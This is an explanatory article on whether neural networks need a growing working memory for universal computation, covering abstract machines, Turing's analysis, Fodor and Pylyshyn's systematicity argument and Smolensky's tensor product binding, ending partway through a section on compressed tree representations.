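# Working memory and universal computation in neural networks

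## Machines with and without a memory that can grow

In the theory of computation, a machine's working memory is the storage it reads and writes during a computation, separate from its built-in rules. The kind and amount of working memory largely determine what the machine can compute. A neural network's built-in rules are its numerical weights, up to billions of them, which normally stay fixed after training. Some researchers have argued that such a network cannot carry out arbitrary symbolic computation, the sort that any ordinary programming language can express, unless it also has a working memory that can grow while it runs. The argument borrows its terms from the study of abstract machines, which long predates modern neural networks.

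### A controller and a store

Four abstract machines matter here. Each has a controller that is always in one of a finite number of states and follows a finite table of rules, but they differ in the storage attached to the controller. The doctoral thesis *Memory and attention in deep learning* (Le, 2019) describes the more powerful machines as the simplest one plus a stack or a tape.

The simplest of these machines is the finite-state machine, which has no storage beyond its current state. It can still do some tasks on inputs of any length. For example, it can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s (the parity problem) by using two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switching between them at every 1. It can't check whether brackets balance in strings of any length, because it would have to keep track of how many brackets are open, and that number has no limit.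 It can do so if the nesting depth is limited, and for one kind of bracket nested at most ten deep, twelve states are enough.

A pushdown machine adds a stack, a pile of symbols on which the controller can put a new symbol or take off the top one. This lets it match brackets, even of several kinds. The machine pushes each opening bracket, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top of the stack matches and removes it. Although the stack can grow without limit, the machine cannot tell in general whether the second half of a string repeats the first, as in 01100110. The stack returns symbols in reverse order, and the controller can reach a buried symbol only by discarding everything above it. So unlimited storage is not sufficient for general computation, which also depends on how the controller can access the storage.

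The linear-space machine, also called a linear bounded automaton, has a head that moves back and forth over the cells holding the input, reading and overwriting them. It can check whether the second half of the input repeats the first by moving between the halves and marking off matching symbols. Its space, the working memory it uses as a function of input length n, is proportional to n. The space hierarchy theorem implies that some problems can be solved with n³ cells but not by any linear-space machine.

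The Turing machine has the same movable head and a tape with no end. Two stacks can replace the tape, one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding those to the right.

### Adding 1 to 1011

Alan Turing described these machines in 1936 and used them to show that no mechanical procedure can decide every statement of first-order logic. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines*, a rule has five parts: the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write there, the direction to move, and the next state.

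A small machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how the parts work together. It follows an example in the Open Logic Project's online simulator, and it has two working states, *right* and *carry*:

- In state *right*, if the symbol is 0 or 1, leave it and move right. If the cell is blank, leave it, move left and go to *carry*.
- In state *carry*, if the symbol is 1, write 0 and move left. If it is 0 or blank, write 1, move left and halt.

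The input is 1011, which is eleven in binary. The digits occupy cells 1 to 4, every other cell is blank, and the head starts at cell 1.

| Step | State | Head at cell | Symbol under head | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 1 | 1 | 1011 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 1011 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 1 | 1011 |
| 4 | right | 5 | blank | 1011 |
| 5 | carry | 4 | 1 | 1011 |
| 6 | carry | 3 | 1 | 1010 |
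| 7 | carry | 2 | 0 | 1000 |
| 8 | halted | 1 | 1 | 1100 |

The result is 1100, or twelve. Each row gives the tape, the head position and the state, which together with the rules determine every later step. The state records only whether the machine is still moving to the end of the number or already carrying, while the tape stores the number itself.

For that reason the same rules work on a number with a thousand digits, and they still work when the answer is longer than the input. If the input is 111, the machine carries past the left end of the number, finds a blank and writes a 1 there, giving 1000. The University of Calgary lecture notes *Turing Machines That Compute Functions* include a proof that an input of h ones always produces a 1 followed by h zeros, so the machine needs one more cell than the input occupies.

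The controller needs the tape because it cannot keep an arbitrarily large number in its state. The blog post *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013) gives the standard argument. A machine can have a state for having read the number 7, but it cannot have one for every number, since there are infinitely many numbers and only finitely many states.

Adding 1 does not need much memory. If the digits arrived lowest first, a finite-state machine could produce the answer in a single pass, with one state for "carry" and one for "no carry". The tape matters in this example because the highest digit comes first and whether it changes depends on the digits after it, so the machine has to read those and then come back.

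### Turing-complete, and unbounded but not infinite

Cui, Wei and He (2026) give the usual definition of Turing-completeness in *Position*, a paper about how far the theory applies to deployed language models. A collection of systems is Turing-complete, or universal, if for every function that some Turing machine computes, the collection contains a system that computes it. The term therefore applies to a class of systems, such as all the programs one could write in Python. Every system in a Turing-complete class therefore has to accept inputs of any length.

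A single machine can be universal in a related sense. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's rule table from its own tape and simulates that machine, which is roughly what a computer does when it runs a program. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine, and therefore any Turing-complete system, can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can.

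The infinite tape in the definition of a Turing machine has caused much confusion. At any step, a computation has used only finitely many cells, because the tape starts out blank except for a finite stretch and the head has visited at most t + 1 cells after t steps. Turing (1950) noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that only a finite part of the store can be in use at any one time, and that one can imagine "more and more being added as required". The tape is better described as unbounded, meaning that it is finite at every moment but the machine's description sets no limit on its size. A tape that came loaded with infinitely many symbols would be different, since it could hold answers that no Turing machine can work out, such as a list of which programs eventually stop.

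Every computer anyone has built has an enormous but finite number of possible states, which makes it a finite-state machine. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2^165,000 possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits. A toy wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits.

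The distinction has almost no practical importance for an individual machine, but it describes a real difference in design. When a computer runs out of memory, its owner can add more, and the same program can then handle the longer input with its rules unchanged. Giving a finite-state machine more memory means adding states, which requires a new rule table. Turing-completeness describes what a design could compute if storage could always be added. It doesn't guarantee that a computation is feasible in practice, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

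### Where a neural network can keep information

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting numbers are the network's activations. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers and shifts each weight w in the direction that reduces the error L, by the rule w ← w − λ ∂L/∂w, where λ is a small step size.

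In a feedforward network the activations run one way, from input to output, and nothing is left over when the next input arrives. A recurrent network has a loop. It reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state vector h, which it updates at each item x:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}W + x_tU + b)

Here W and U are tables of weights, b is a set of constants and f is the simple function. Two units are enough for the parity problem. Their activations, a and b, both start at zero. At each new digit x, the new a is max(0, x + a − 2b) and the new b is max(0, x + a − 2b − 1), both computed from the old values. Then a − 2b is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. For the input 111, the pair (a, b) takes the values (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0), so a − 2b is 1, 0, 1. This network does the same job as the two-state machine. Its state vector has a fixed number of entries however long the sequence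 gets, so it can store more information only by using more digits in each entry.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such loop. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Its central operation, attention, computes three more vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. A token can therefore draw on information from any earlier token. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) recount in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that researchers first developed attention to retrieve earlier data from a history of varying length.

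A language model of this type outputs a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can attend to in one pass. Because its output becomes part of its next input, the model can store intermediate results in the text. To determine whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, for example, it can write the running answer after each digit, and the last one is the final answer. These intermediate tokens are called a chain of thought, and in theory they vastly increase what a transformer can compute.

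These systems can store information in four places. The weights hold what the network learned in training. The activations, which include a recurrent network's state vector, hold what the network has computed from the current input. The context window holds the input tokens and the model's output so far, and the model ordinarily only appends to it. Some systems also have an external memory, which is storage outside the network that it uses through read and write actions. Le surveys designs in which a recurrent network controls a separate table of memory slots. With current language models, the external memory is more likely to be files or a database, and ordinary software called the context manager determines which tokens enter the window at each step. In the deployed models that Cui and colleagues describe, the weights, the window length and the precision (the number of bits per number)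 are fixed, so only the external memory can grow.

A model's weights are by far its largest store. They hold facts and habits from training, and Le calls them long-term memory, in contrast to the working memory of a recurrent state. But they are the same for every input and don't change during a computation. Turing pictured a computer as a human clerk with a book of rules and an unlimited supply of paper, and the weights correspond to the book. Adding weights may give the model better rules, but it doesn't give it a place to write intermediate results, such as the carry in an addition.

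A network's weights could be allowed to change during use, and they would then count as working memory by the definition above. Ordinary training is a poor way to do this because each example shifts a great many weights by a small amount. That suits learning patterns gradually, but not storing one exact digit and replacing it a moment later. The number of weights would also stay the same. Building a bigger network for each longer input adds capacity, but it resembles adding a new state for every number. Cui and colleagues call the result a scaling family, a series of different models rather than one fixed system that handles inputs of every length.

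The claim about neural networks is that a network with fixed weights cannot do general symbolic computation without something that serves the same purpose as a Turing machine's tape. Whether that is right depends partly on theory and partly on whether any of the candidates (the digits of an activation, a bank of memory slots, the context window, a store run by software) can serve that purpose. Something other than memory may also be the limit. A pushdown machine has unlimited storage but still cannot check whether the second half of a string repeats the first. A network with ample storage might likewise fail because it cannot find what it stored, because training never taught it to use the storage, or because it makes a small mistake in a long computation.

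## Why general symbolic computation seems to need unbounded memory

The argument that a neural network needs a memory that can grow has three steps:

1. For some computable tasks, the number of different pasts a machine has to keep apart goes up with the length of the input.
2. A store of fixed size has a fixed number of states, so it can keep only a fixed number of pasts apart.
3. A system that can compute everything computable must therefore be able to take on more storage than its own description sets aside.

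The counting behind the first two steps is simple and hardly controversial. But people disagree about what the conclusion means for physical machines, which are all finite, and about whether a mind has to be universal.

### Counting the pasts

No finite-state machine can check whether brackets of one kind balance in strings of every length. If a machine has m states and is run separately on strings of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m opening brackets, two of those m + 1 runs, with i and j opening brackets, must end in the same state. If i closing brackets are then added to both strings, the first balances and the second doesn't, but the machine gives the same answer to both because it reads the same symbols from the same state. For example, a machine with states for "none open", "one open" and "two or more open" treats (()) and ((()) alike, and a fourth state would only move the mistake one level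 deeper.

The memory this task needs grows very slowly, though. Distinguishing every depth from 0 to n takes n + 1 states, or log₂(n + 1) bits, so 20 bits are enough for a million levels. At a billion brackets a second, a 64-bit counter would take over 500 years to overflow.

Copying a string requires memory that grows with the string's length. Suppose a machine reads n bits followed by a marker, then has to write the same n bits without rereading them. There are 2ⁿ possible strings. If two of them left the machine in the same state at the marker, it would write the same output for both, so one copy would be wrong. The machine therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, or n bits of memory, however it encodes the string. For a string of 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ states.

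Copying needs unbounded memory only if the machine can't look back, because a machine that could reread the string could copy it with a handful of states. Rereading doesn't help a finite-state machine check that brackets match, because one that can move back and forth over its input, but can't write on it, recognises exactly the same sets of strings as one that reads the input once.

Ordinary multiplication has the same problem as brackets. Suppose two binary numbers arrive lowest digit first, one digit of each per step, and the machine writes one digit of the answer per step. To multiply 2ⁿ by itself, the machine reads n zeros and then a 1 from each number, and it should write 2n zeros and then a 1. After reading the two 1s, it has no more input, but it still has to write n − 1 zeros before the final 1. If n is larger than its number of states, it must enter some state twice before writing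 the 1. Since it has no input left, it then loops and never writes the 1.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, applied this kind of counting to recurrent networks. With k kinds of bracket nested D deep, there are kᴰ possible sequences of open brackets, and the network has to keep them all apart to close the brackets in the right order. A network of N units that each store p bits has 2^(Np) possible states, so 2^(Np) must be at least kᴰ, which means N must be at least D log₂ k / p. The bound holds for any update rule, even one with unlimited computing power, so better training can't reduce the number of units needed.

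### What a fixed store rules out

The step about fixed stores applies to any system whose parts and precision do not change, such as a language model that reads a limited window of text. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine if it always picks the most likely next token. There are finitely many tokens, so there are finitely many possible windows, and each window determines the next one unless new input arrives. With 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10^5000 possible full windows, which is a huge but fixed number. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, similarly show that no single transformer with fixed, finite precision can reproduce certain Turing machines, including ones for arithmetic, on inputs of every length.

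An activation with unlimited precision could hold unlimited symbols. Without such precision, general symbolic computation requires memory that can grow, a condition that *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) calls memory expansion. The paper uses the word "descriptor" for whatever specifies which function a system computes. For a computer, that is the program, and for a neural network, it is the list of units, connections, weights and activation functions. Memory expansion requires that the descriptor not limit how much memory the system uses, so the system must be able to recruit more memory after it receives its input or while it is computing.

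Akhlaghpour calls unbounded memory necessary but not sufficient for universal computation. A machine that writes an endless log and never reads it back has unbounded storage, but it can do no more than a finite-state machine. A pushdown machine, which has an unlimited stack, also falls short of universal computation.

Viriyasuthee found the same gap in language-model agents that keep notes outside the model. If the notes form a network of linked items, and the agent can move between them and rewrite them, the system is Turing-complete. If the agent can only open sub-tasks under its current task, with a limit on the number for each task, and can't rewrite what it has finished, the system has only the power of a pushdown machine. The tree of sub-tasks can still grow to any depth, but the agent has to finish the most recent one first.

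### Turing's human computer

The best-known version of the argument, in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), is about people. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Turing needed to show that his machines could compute whatever such a person could. His justification, given early in the paper, was that "the human memory is necessarily limited".

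Turing imagined a person computing on squared paper, which he reduced to a single strip of squares. The person can see at most B squares at once and has a finite number of "states of mind". In one simple step, the person changes at most one symbol and shifts attention by at most a fixed distance.

Turing defended the limits by considering what a person can reliably tell apart. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would differ by arbitrarily little, and if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so similar that they would be confused. For the limit on squares observed at once, he noted that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A person has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil.

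Turing thought the limit on states of mind barely restricts computation, because the person can write more symbols on the paper instead of using more complicated states. But the counting proofs show that no fixed number of states can replace paper that keeps growing.

He also gave a second version, in which the person stops after every step and forgets everything. Before stopping, the person writes a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper are enough to determine the rest of the calculation. Viriyasuthee's Turing-complete agent works similarly. Its decision-making part keeps nothing between steps, and its notes hold both the simulated machine's state and the symbols.

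Turing admitted that arguments like these are ultimately appeals to intuition. He also assumed a supply of paper, so his analysis doesn't show how much a person could compute without it.

### The memory need not be a tape

A universal system can use a queue instead of a tape. The controller adds symbols at the back and takes them from the front. To imitate a Turing machine, it stores the tape's contents in the queue, with a mark at the position of the head. For each step of the Turing machine, it moves every symbol from the front to the back, changing the symbols next to the mark as they pass. Because symbols return to the queue, the controller can reach any of them without losing the others, which it can't do in general with a single stack.

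Two counters are also enough for universal computation, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. A counter holds a whole number, and the controller can add 1, subtract 1 and check for zero. A number x can represent a stack of binary digits, because putting digit b on the stack turns x into 2x + b, and halving x removes the top digit, which is the remainder. Two such numbers, x and y, can therefore represent two stacks, which together can simulate a tape. One counter can hold both of them, plus a scratch number z, as the single number 2ˣ3ʸ5ᶻ, and the other counter helps with the multiplying and dividing. The resulting machine is universal but too slow to be practical. For a tape with just ten digits on each side of the head, the counter may have to hold a number more than 1,500 digits long, which the machine reaches by adding 1 at a time.

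Some universal systems have no separate controller. In combinatory logic, a computation rewrites an expression using two rules, which turn Kxy into x and Sxyz into xz(yz). The expression is the memory, and it can grow because the S rule copies z. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with eight entries. It is universal if the cells on either side of the input start in a suitable repeating pattern. Conway's Game of Life, which uses a two-dimensional grid, is universal too. In all of these systems the rules stay fixed while the queue, the numbers, the expression or the active region of cells grows.

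A system isn't Turing-complete just because it has NAND gates, even though they can build any logic circuit. Akhlaghpour lists the belief that it is as a common misconception. A circuit without loops has a fixed number of inputs, which makes it equivalent to a look-up table. No single circuit of this kind can find the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7. A finite-state machine with seven states can. It keeps the remainder so far, r, and at each digit d it moves to the remainder of 10r + d divided by 7. For 365 it goes to 3, then 1, then 1, and 365 is indeed 7 × 52 + 1. Loops of gates can store bits, but a fixed number of loops stores a fixed number of bits, so adding them gives a finite-state machine at best.

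### A log, or a pencil

Put another way, the system needs two abilities. It must keep a state and update it repeatedly, computing each new state from the last. It must also be able to look up any earlier state without error, tell different states apart and put them in the right order.

These two abilities are sufficient. At each step, the system logs the controller's state, the head's position and the symbol the head leaves there, and it never has to erase an entry. To read a cell, it finds the latest entry for that position, or uses the original input if there is none. When the machine that adds 1 to 1011 returns to cell 4 at step 5, the latest entry for cell 4 is from step 3, when the machine left a 1 there.

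This result is useful because it means an append-only record can replace a rewritable tape, but it doesn't remove the need for unbounded memory. The log gains an entry at every step, so it usually takes up much more room than the tape would. The position numbers also get longer, and eventually the controller can't hold one in its finite state. It then has to compare them digit by digit, as Turing's human computer does with long numbers. "Reliable access to history" therefore includes storage that grows, a way to find things in it and freedom from errors, and a neural network could lack any of these.

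Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses the term externalisation for keeping the working space outside a fixed program. Choi's example is a man with a scratchpad who can only add single digits with a carry. To work out 3 × 4, he writes a running total (3, 6, 9, 12) with a counter beside it and stops when the counter reaches 4. For 34 × 27, he uses the same rules and more paper. Someone who multiplies reliably with a pencil may well fail without one, even though they know the same rules.

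Choi then defines "knowing" a subject as having a description that stays the same size while the number of independent answers the system can give grows without limit. By this definition, a multiplication procedure knows multiplication, but a circuit that adds n-digit numbers does not know addition, because a longer sum needs a bigger circuit. The description does not include the scratch paper the procedure uses. This makes sense for a definition of knowledge, but it assumes the supply of working space that the memory argument is about. Choi counts large language models among the systems that know, which is right only if they keep getting more space.

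### The objection that every machine is finite

Every physical computer is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, and finite-state machines can't do general symbolic computation, so it seems that laptops can't either. Akhlaghpour cites van der Velde, who argued in 1993 that the finite-state machine is the right model for physical systems.

Noosphere89 (2025) passed on Akhlaghpour's answer in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but some commenters weren't convinced. The commenter β-redex pointed out that a machine with n bits has 2ⁿ states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. It is therefore possible in principle to decide whether any program on that machine halts, which is impossible for Turing machines in general. Another commenter, jbash, noted that buying more memory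 doesn't always remove the limit, because a program for the 6502, a processor found in early home computers, can't use more than 64 kibibytes.

Akhlaghpour argues that universality depends on where a machine's memory limit comes from. Hardware limits a computer's memory, while the rule table limits a finite-state machine's, so only the computer can take on more storage with its program unchanged. The finite-state machine is also an idealisation, since it reads inputs of any length and never runs out of time or energy. If we drop those assumptions because no physical machine meets them, it becomes a look-up table. It seems arbitrary to allow unlimited input and time but not unlimited storage.

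This answer mostly works. β-redex's point about halting is correct, but a machine with only 300 bits has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no one could carry out the check. The 6502 is a better objection because its design does limit its memory, but not every design does. A Turing machine's head uses no addresses because it only moves to the next cell, and some programming languages allow numbers of any length. So one has to ask whether the design of each system, including each kind of neural network, caps its memory. The remaining disagreement was partly about definitions, as Noosphere89 acknowledged. For jbash, a device is Turing-complete only if it never runs out of storage, and no device meets that standard.

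β-redex thought it more interesting to ask why unbounded machines are such good models of bounded ones. Part of the reason is that the description of an unbounded machine is so much shorter. Choi calculates that a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Hewitt and colleagues give an example with brackets. With 100,000 kinds of bracket nested up to three deep, a network with one unit for each state would need about 10²⁰ units. They constructed an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, that does the same job with 150 units by treating its activations as a small stack. One rule for adding and removing items replaces a separate entry for every possible situation.

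The LSTM example also weakens the case for unbounded memory. Its 150 units are a finite-state machine, and they work well because the nesting never goes deeper than three. The network was practical because it organised its memory well, and that memory did not have to grow. So the reply about short descriptions supports a structured store that the network can read and write. The case for a store with no upper limit rests on the other reply, that we want the same system to handle inputs of any length.

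Neither reply settles the matter for brains. We can add memory to a computer without changing its program, but we can't add neurons to a person in the middle of a sum. A person with enough paper meets the condition easily. Akhlaghpour suggests that a brain could also meet it if it grew new components while computing, or if it had a very large reserve of dormant units to use as general storage. Whether the brain has a store of that kind is an open question, though the psychologist Randy Gallistel and his co-author Adam King have argued that it must.

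### Whether minds need to be universal

Perhaps people and animals manage without universal computation. Even language, often given as an example of unlimited structure, seems to need little memory. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that clauses nested inside one another, as in "the mouse the cat chased escaped", rarely go more than three deep. By their formula, tracking three levels of nested brackets takes about 50 bits, even with 100,000 kinds of bracket. Choi adds that "universality is not required for knowing". A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic without being universal.

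Akhlaghpour finds it hard to believe that evolution missed something as useful as universal computation. People have discovered universality in systems that nobody designed as computers, such as Rule 110 and the Game of Life. Evolution has produced eyes that follow the principles of optics, and he thinks a universal computer is easier to build than an eye. He also argues that it need not take more resources than a weaker computer, since we now put microprocessors into devices that don't strictly need them. The argument is suggestive at best, because Rule 110 and the Game of Life run on unlimited, noise-free grids, while cells are limited and noisy. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation*, he said that the argument rests on intuition. When Middlebrooks asked why we aren't much better at mathematics if our brains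 are universal, Akhlaghpour could only point out that some people are very good at it.

His second argument is about learning. A learner searches through the functions its system can represent. If those are only look-up tables, the learner might pass every test of addition it has seen without learning to add, whereas a learner that can represent programs might find one that works for all numbers. This is a good argument against look-up tables, but it doesn't show that the system must be universal. Even a finite-state machine can add numbers of any length if it reads the lowest digits first. Multiplication would have been a better example, since no finite-state machine can multiply numbers of every length.

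The objection about minds also doesn't refute the original claim, which is that a system needs memory that can grow if it is to carry out arbitrary symbolic computation. If people don't do such computation in their heads, they are not a counterexample. The objection does weaken a common reply to the claim, which is that neural networks must be enough because human brains are neural networks and can reason. People usually write things down during long calculations, so they don't rely on their brains alone.

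## Symbols, variables and the ability to find what was stored

A person multiplying on paper has to know which digits are the running total and which are the counter. More paper won't help if they mix the two up. Similarly, the rule "if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z" works for any three people, but only if the system keeps each person attached to the right letter while applying it. Computer scientists call this variable binding.

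Symbolic rules also have to follow pointers. If a program sets x to 7 and y to x, then looking up y gives the name x, which the program has to look up to get 7. And a whole structure can fill a single role. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", what Bill thinks is a sentence with its own roles, which could contain another sentence, and so on to any depth.

### John loves Mary

Suppose a network has one unit for each person and each verb, and it represents a sentence by turning on the units for its words. It turns on the same three units, *John*, *loves* and *Mary*, for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the network's later computation cannot depend on who loves whom.

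The obvious fix is to give each person two units, one for each role. "John loves Mary" then activates *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient*, while "Mary loves John" activates a different set of units. This fails when there are two clauses. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 critique of neural-network models of the mind, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because *Mary-patient* doesn't indicate whether Mary is loved or hated.

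The network confuses these sentences because its code leaves out which items belong together, not because it lacks capacity. With 1,000 people and 100 verbs, it has 2,100 units, which can store 2,100 bits if each is on or off. There are 10¹⁶ two-clause sentences of this kind, and 54 bits are enough to give each one its own number, so the network has almost forty times the storage it needs.

One could add a unit for every combination, such as *John-loves-Mary*. That takes 100 million units for single clauses, and the network still couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary", since both turn on the same two units. Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that a scheme like this would need about as many units as there are sentences in the language.

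### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn used these examples in a larger argument against connectionism, the approach that models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They defended what they called the classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. In a classical machine, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part, and a rule can derive the second from the first using only its form. In the networks they criticised, a unit labelled "A and B" can excite a unit labelled "A", but the labels only help the reader, and neither unit is part of the other.

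Fodor and Pylyshyn's productivity argument starts from the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody does so in practice, but people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as a sign that what people know stays the same while their working resources change. To explain that, a theory has to separate memory from program, as a Turing machine does with its tape and its rules. They argued that a connectionist network, like a finite-state machine, becomes a different machine when it gains memory, because adding memory means adding units, which changes the connections. They concluded that connectionist architectures "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory".

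This is the clearest early statement of the claim that networks need a memory that can grow. It is correct about networks that keep everything in their units and weights, which were the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. It doesn't apply to a network that reads and writes a separate store, which can grow while the units and weights stay fixed.

The premise that people have an unlimited capacity is harder to defend. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already rejected it, citing sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily understand other recursive sentences, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, where each new clause is added to the end of the last. But a finite-state machine can check sentences of that kind at any length because it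 never has to return to an unfinished clause, so the example doesn't show that people need a growing memory. After giving this example, Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves set the productivity argument aside and moved to one that doesn't depend on unlimited capacity.

That argument is about systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is what one would expect if sentences are built from reusable parts. It would be surprising if people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the same of thoughts, and probably of animals' thoughts too. They also applied the argument to reasoning. Anyone who infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infers it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A network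 with a separate unit for each premise could easily make one inference and not the other, or its inferences could depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it learned the premise.

A modeller can wire a network so that it has no such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory has to explain why nature produces no other kind of mind. This was a fair objection to the models of the time. But the systematicity argument supports a different conclusion from the productivity argument. A system that knows three people and two verbs can be perfectly systematic with a few bits of memory. It needs a way to combine parts, which a larger store wouldn't provide.

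### Bindings as products

The best-known connectionist answer came from Paul Smolensky, who began work on it as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of roles with a filler in each. Every role and every filler is a vector, which in a network is a pattern of activity. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers called the outer product, f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

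M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_m ⊗ r_m

A small example shows that the sum keeps the bindings apart. Let John be (1, 1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1, 1), and let the role of agent be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of patient be (0.8, −0.6). The verb would need a third role, so leave it out. The two sentences then give these tables:

| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
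| Row 2 | 1.4, 0.2 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Multiplying each row by the agent vector and adding the products shows who does the loving in "John loves Mary". Row 1 gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, row 2 gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 and row 3 gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The result is (1, 1, 0), which is John. Multiplying by the patient vector gives Mary. All six numbers help to represent both people, so John is not stored in a separate place.

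Smolensky's scheme can follow pointers by using the pattern retrieved in one lookup as the role in the next. If the table holds x ⊗ y + 7 ⊗ x, multiplying it by y gives x, and multiplying it by x then gives 7.

The scheme can only represent distinctions that its roles capture. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the network can use compound roles such as *agent of loving*, which are outer products of a verb and a role. But "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" then gives the same sum as "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary", so the roles must also mark the clause. A person or a learning procedure has to choose roles that fit the task.

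### How many bindings fit

Recovery was exact in the example because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are not at right angles, the network may have to multiply by a specially computed vector instead of the role itself. At most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so exact recall is limited to d roles.

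Beyond that limit, or with roles chosen at random, the fillers start to leak into one another. Suppose a table holds m bindings, the fillers all have length 1, and the roles are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Multiplying by the role r_i gives

M r_i = f_i + Σ_{k≠i} (r_k · r_i) f_k

Here f_i is the filler we want, and the sum is crosstalk from the other m − 1 bindings. The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The dot product of two random unit vectors therefore has an average of zero and an average square of 1/d. The unwanted fillers have random signs, so the cross terms in the crosstalk's squared length average to zero. This leaves an average squared length of (m − 1)/d, so the crosstalk's typical size is √((m − 1)/d).

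With 1,000 dimensions, crosstalk is a tenth the size of the filler at 11 bindings, about a third at 101, and equal to it at 1,001. Smolensky made a more pessimistic estimate by adding up the absolute sizes of all the intrusions, as if none of them cancelled. By that estimate, the intrusions match the filler at about 41 bindings, but he noted that the figure was very conservative.

A computer with 40 registers holds 40 items perfectly and has no room for another, whereas a table of this kind can store another binding but slightly blurs all the others. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. The blur is tolerable if the network can compare the result with a list of known fillers and choose the closest, but in long computations a small error in one lookup becomes a wrong address in the next.

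Each level of nesting multiplies the pattern by another role vector, so with d-dimensional roles, a filler with n entries at depth k takes n × dᵏ units. With 100 entries and 10-dimensional roles, that is 1,000 units at depth one and 10 million at depth five. Smolensky showed that simple linear operations on these patterns can implement a stack. To remove the top item, the network shifts every remaining item's role along by one. But his proof assumed an infinite supply of independent role vectors, which requires infinitely many units. Tensor products therefore let a network address its memory without increasing the memory's size.

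### Compressed trees and fast weights

Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist, tried to avoid the growth in units by compressing every structure into a vector of the same size. In his recursive auto-associative memory, published in 1990, an encoder compresses two vectors of k numbers into one, and a decoder is meant to recover the original two. To store "John loves Mary", the encoder first combines *loves* with *Mary* and then combines the result with *John*. Because the encoder's output is the same size as each input, it can be encoded again, to any depth. Training adjusts the weights until the decoder's output matches the encoder's input.

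The fixed size limits how much can be stored, regardless of training. Fifty units with 8 bits each hold 400 bits, enough for 40 words from a vocabulary of 1,024 at 10 bits a word. In practice the capacity is lower, because the decoder works from the top down and each level adds error to the levels below it.

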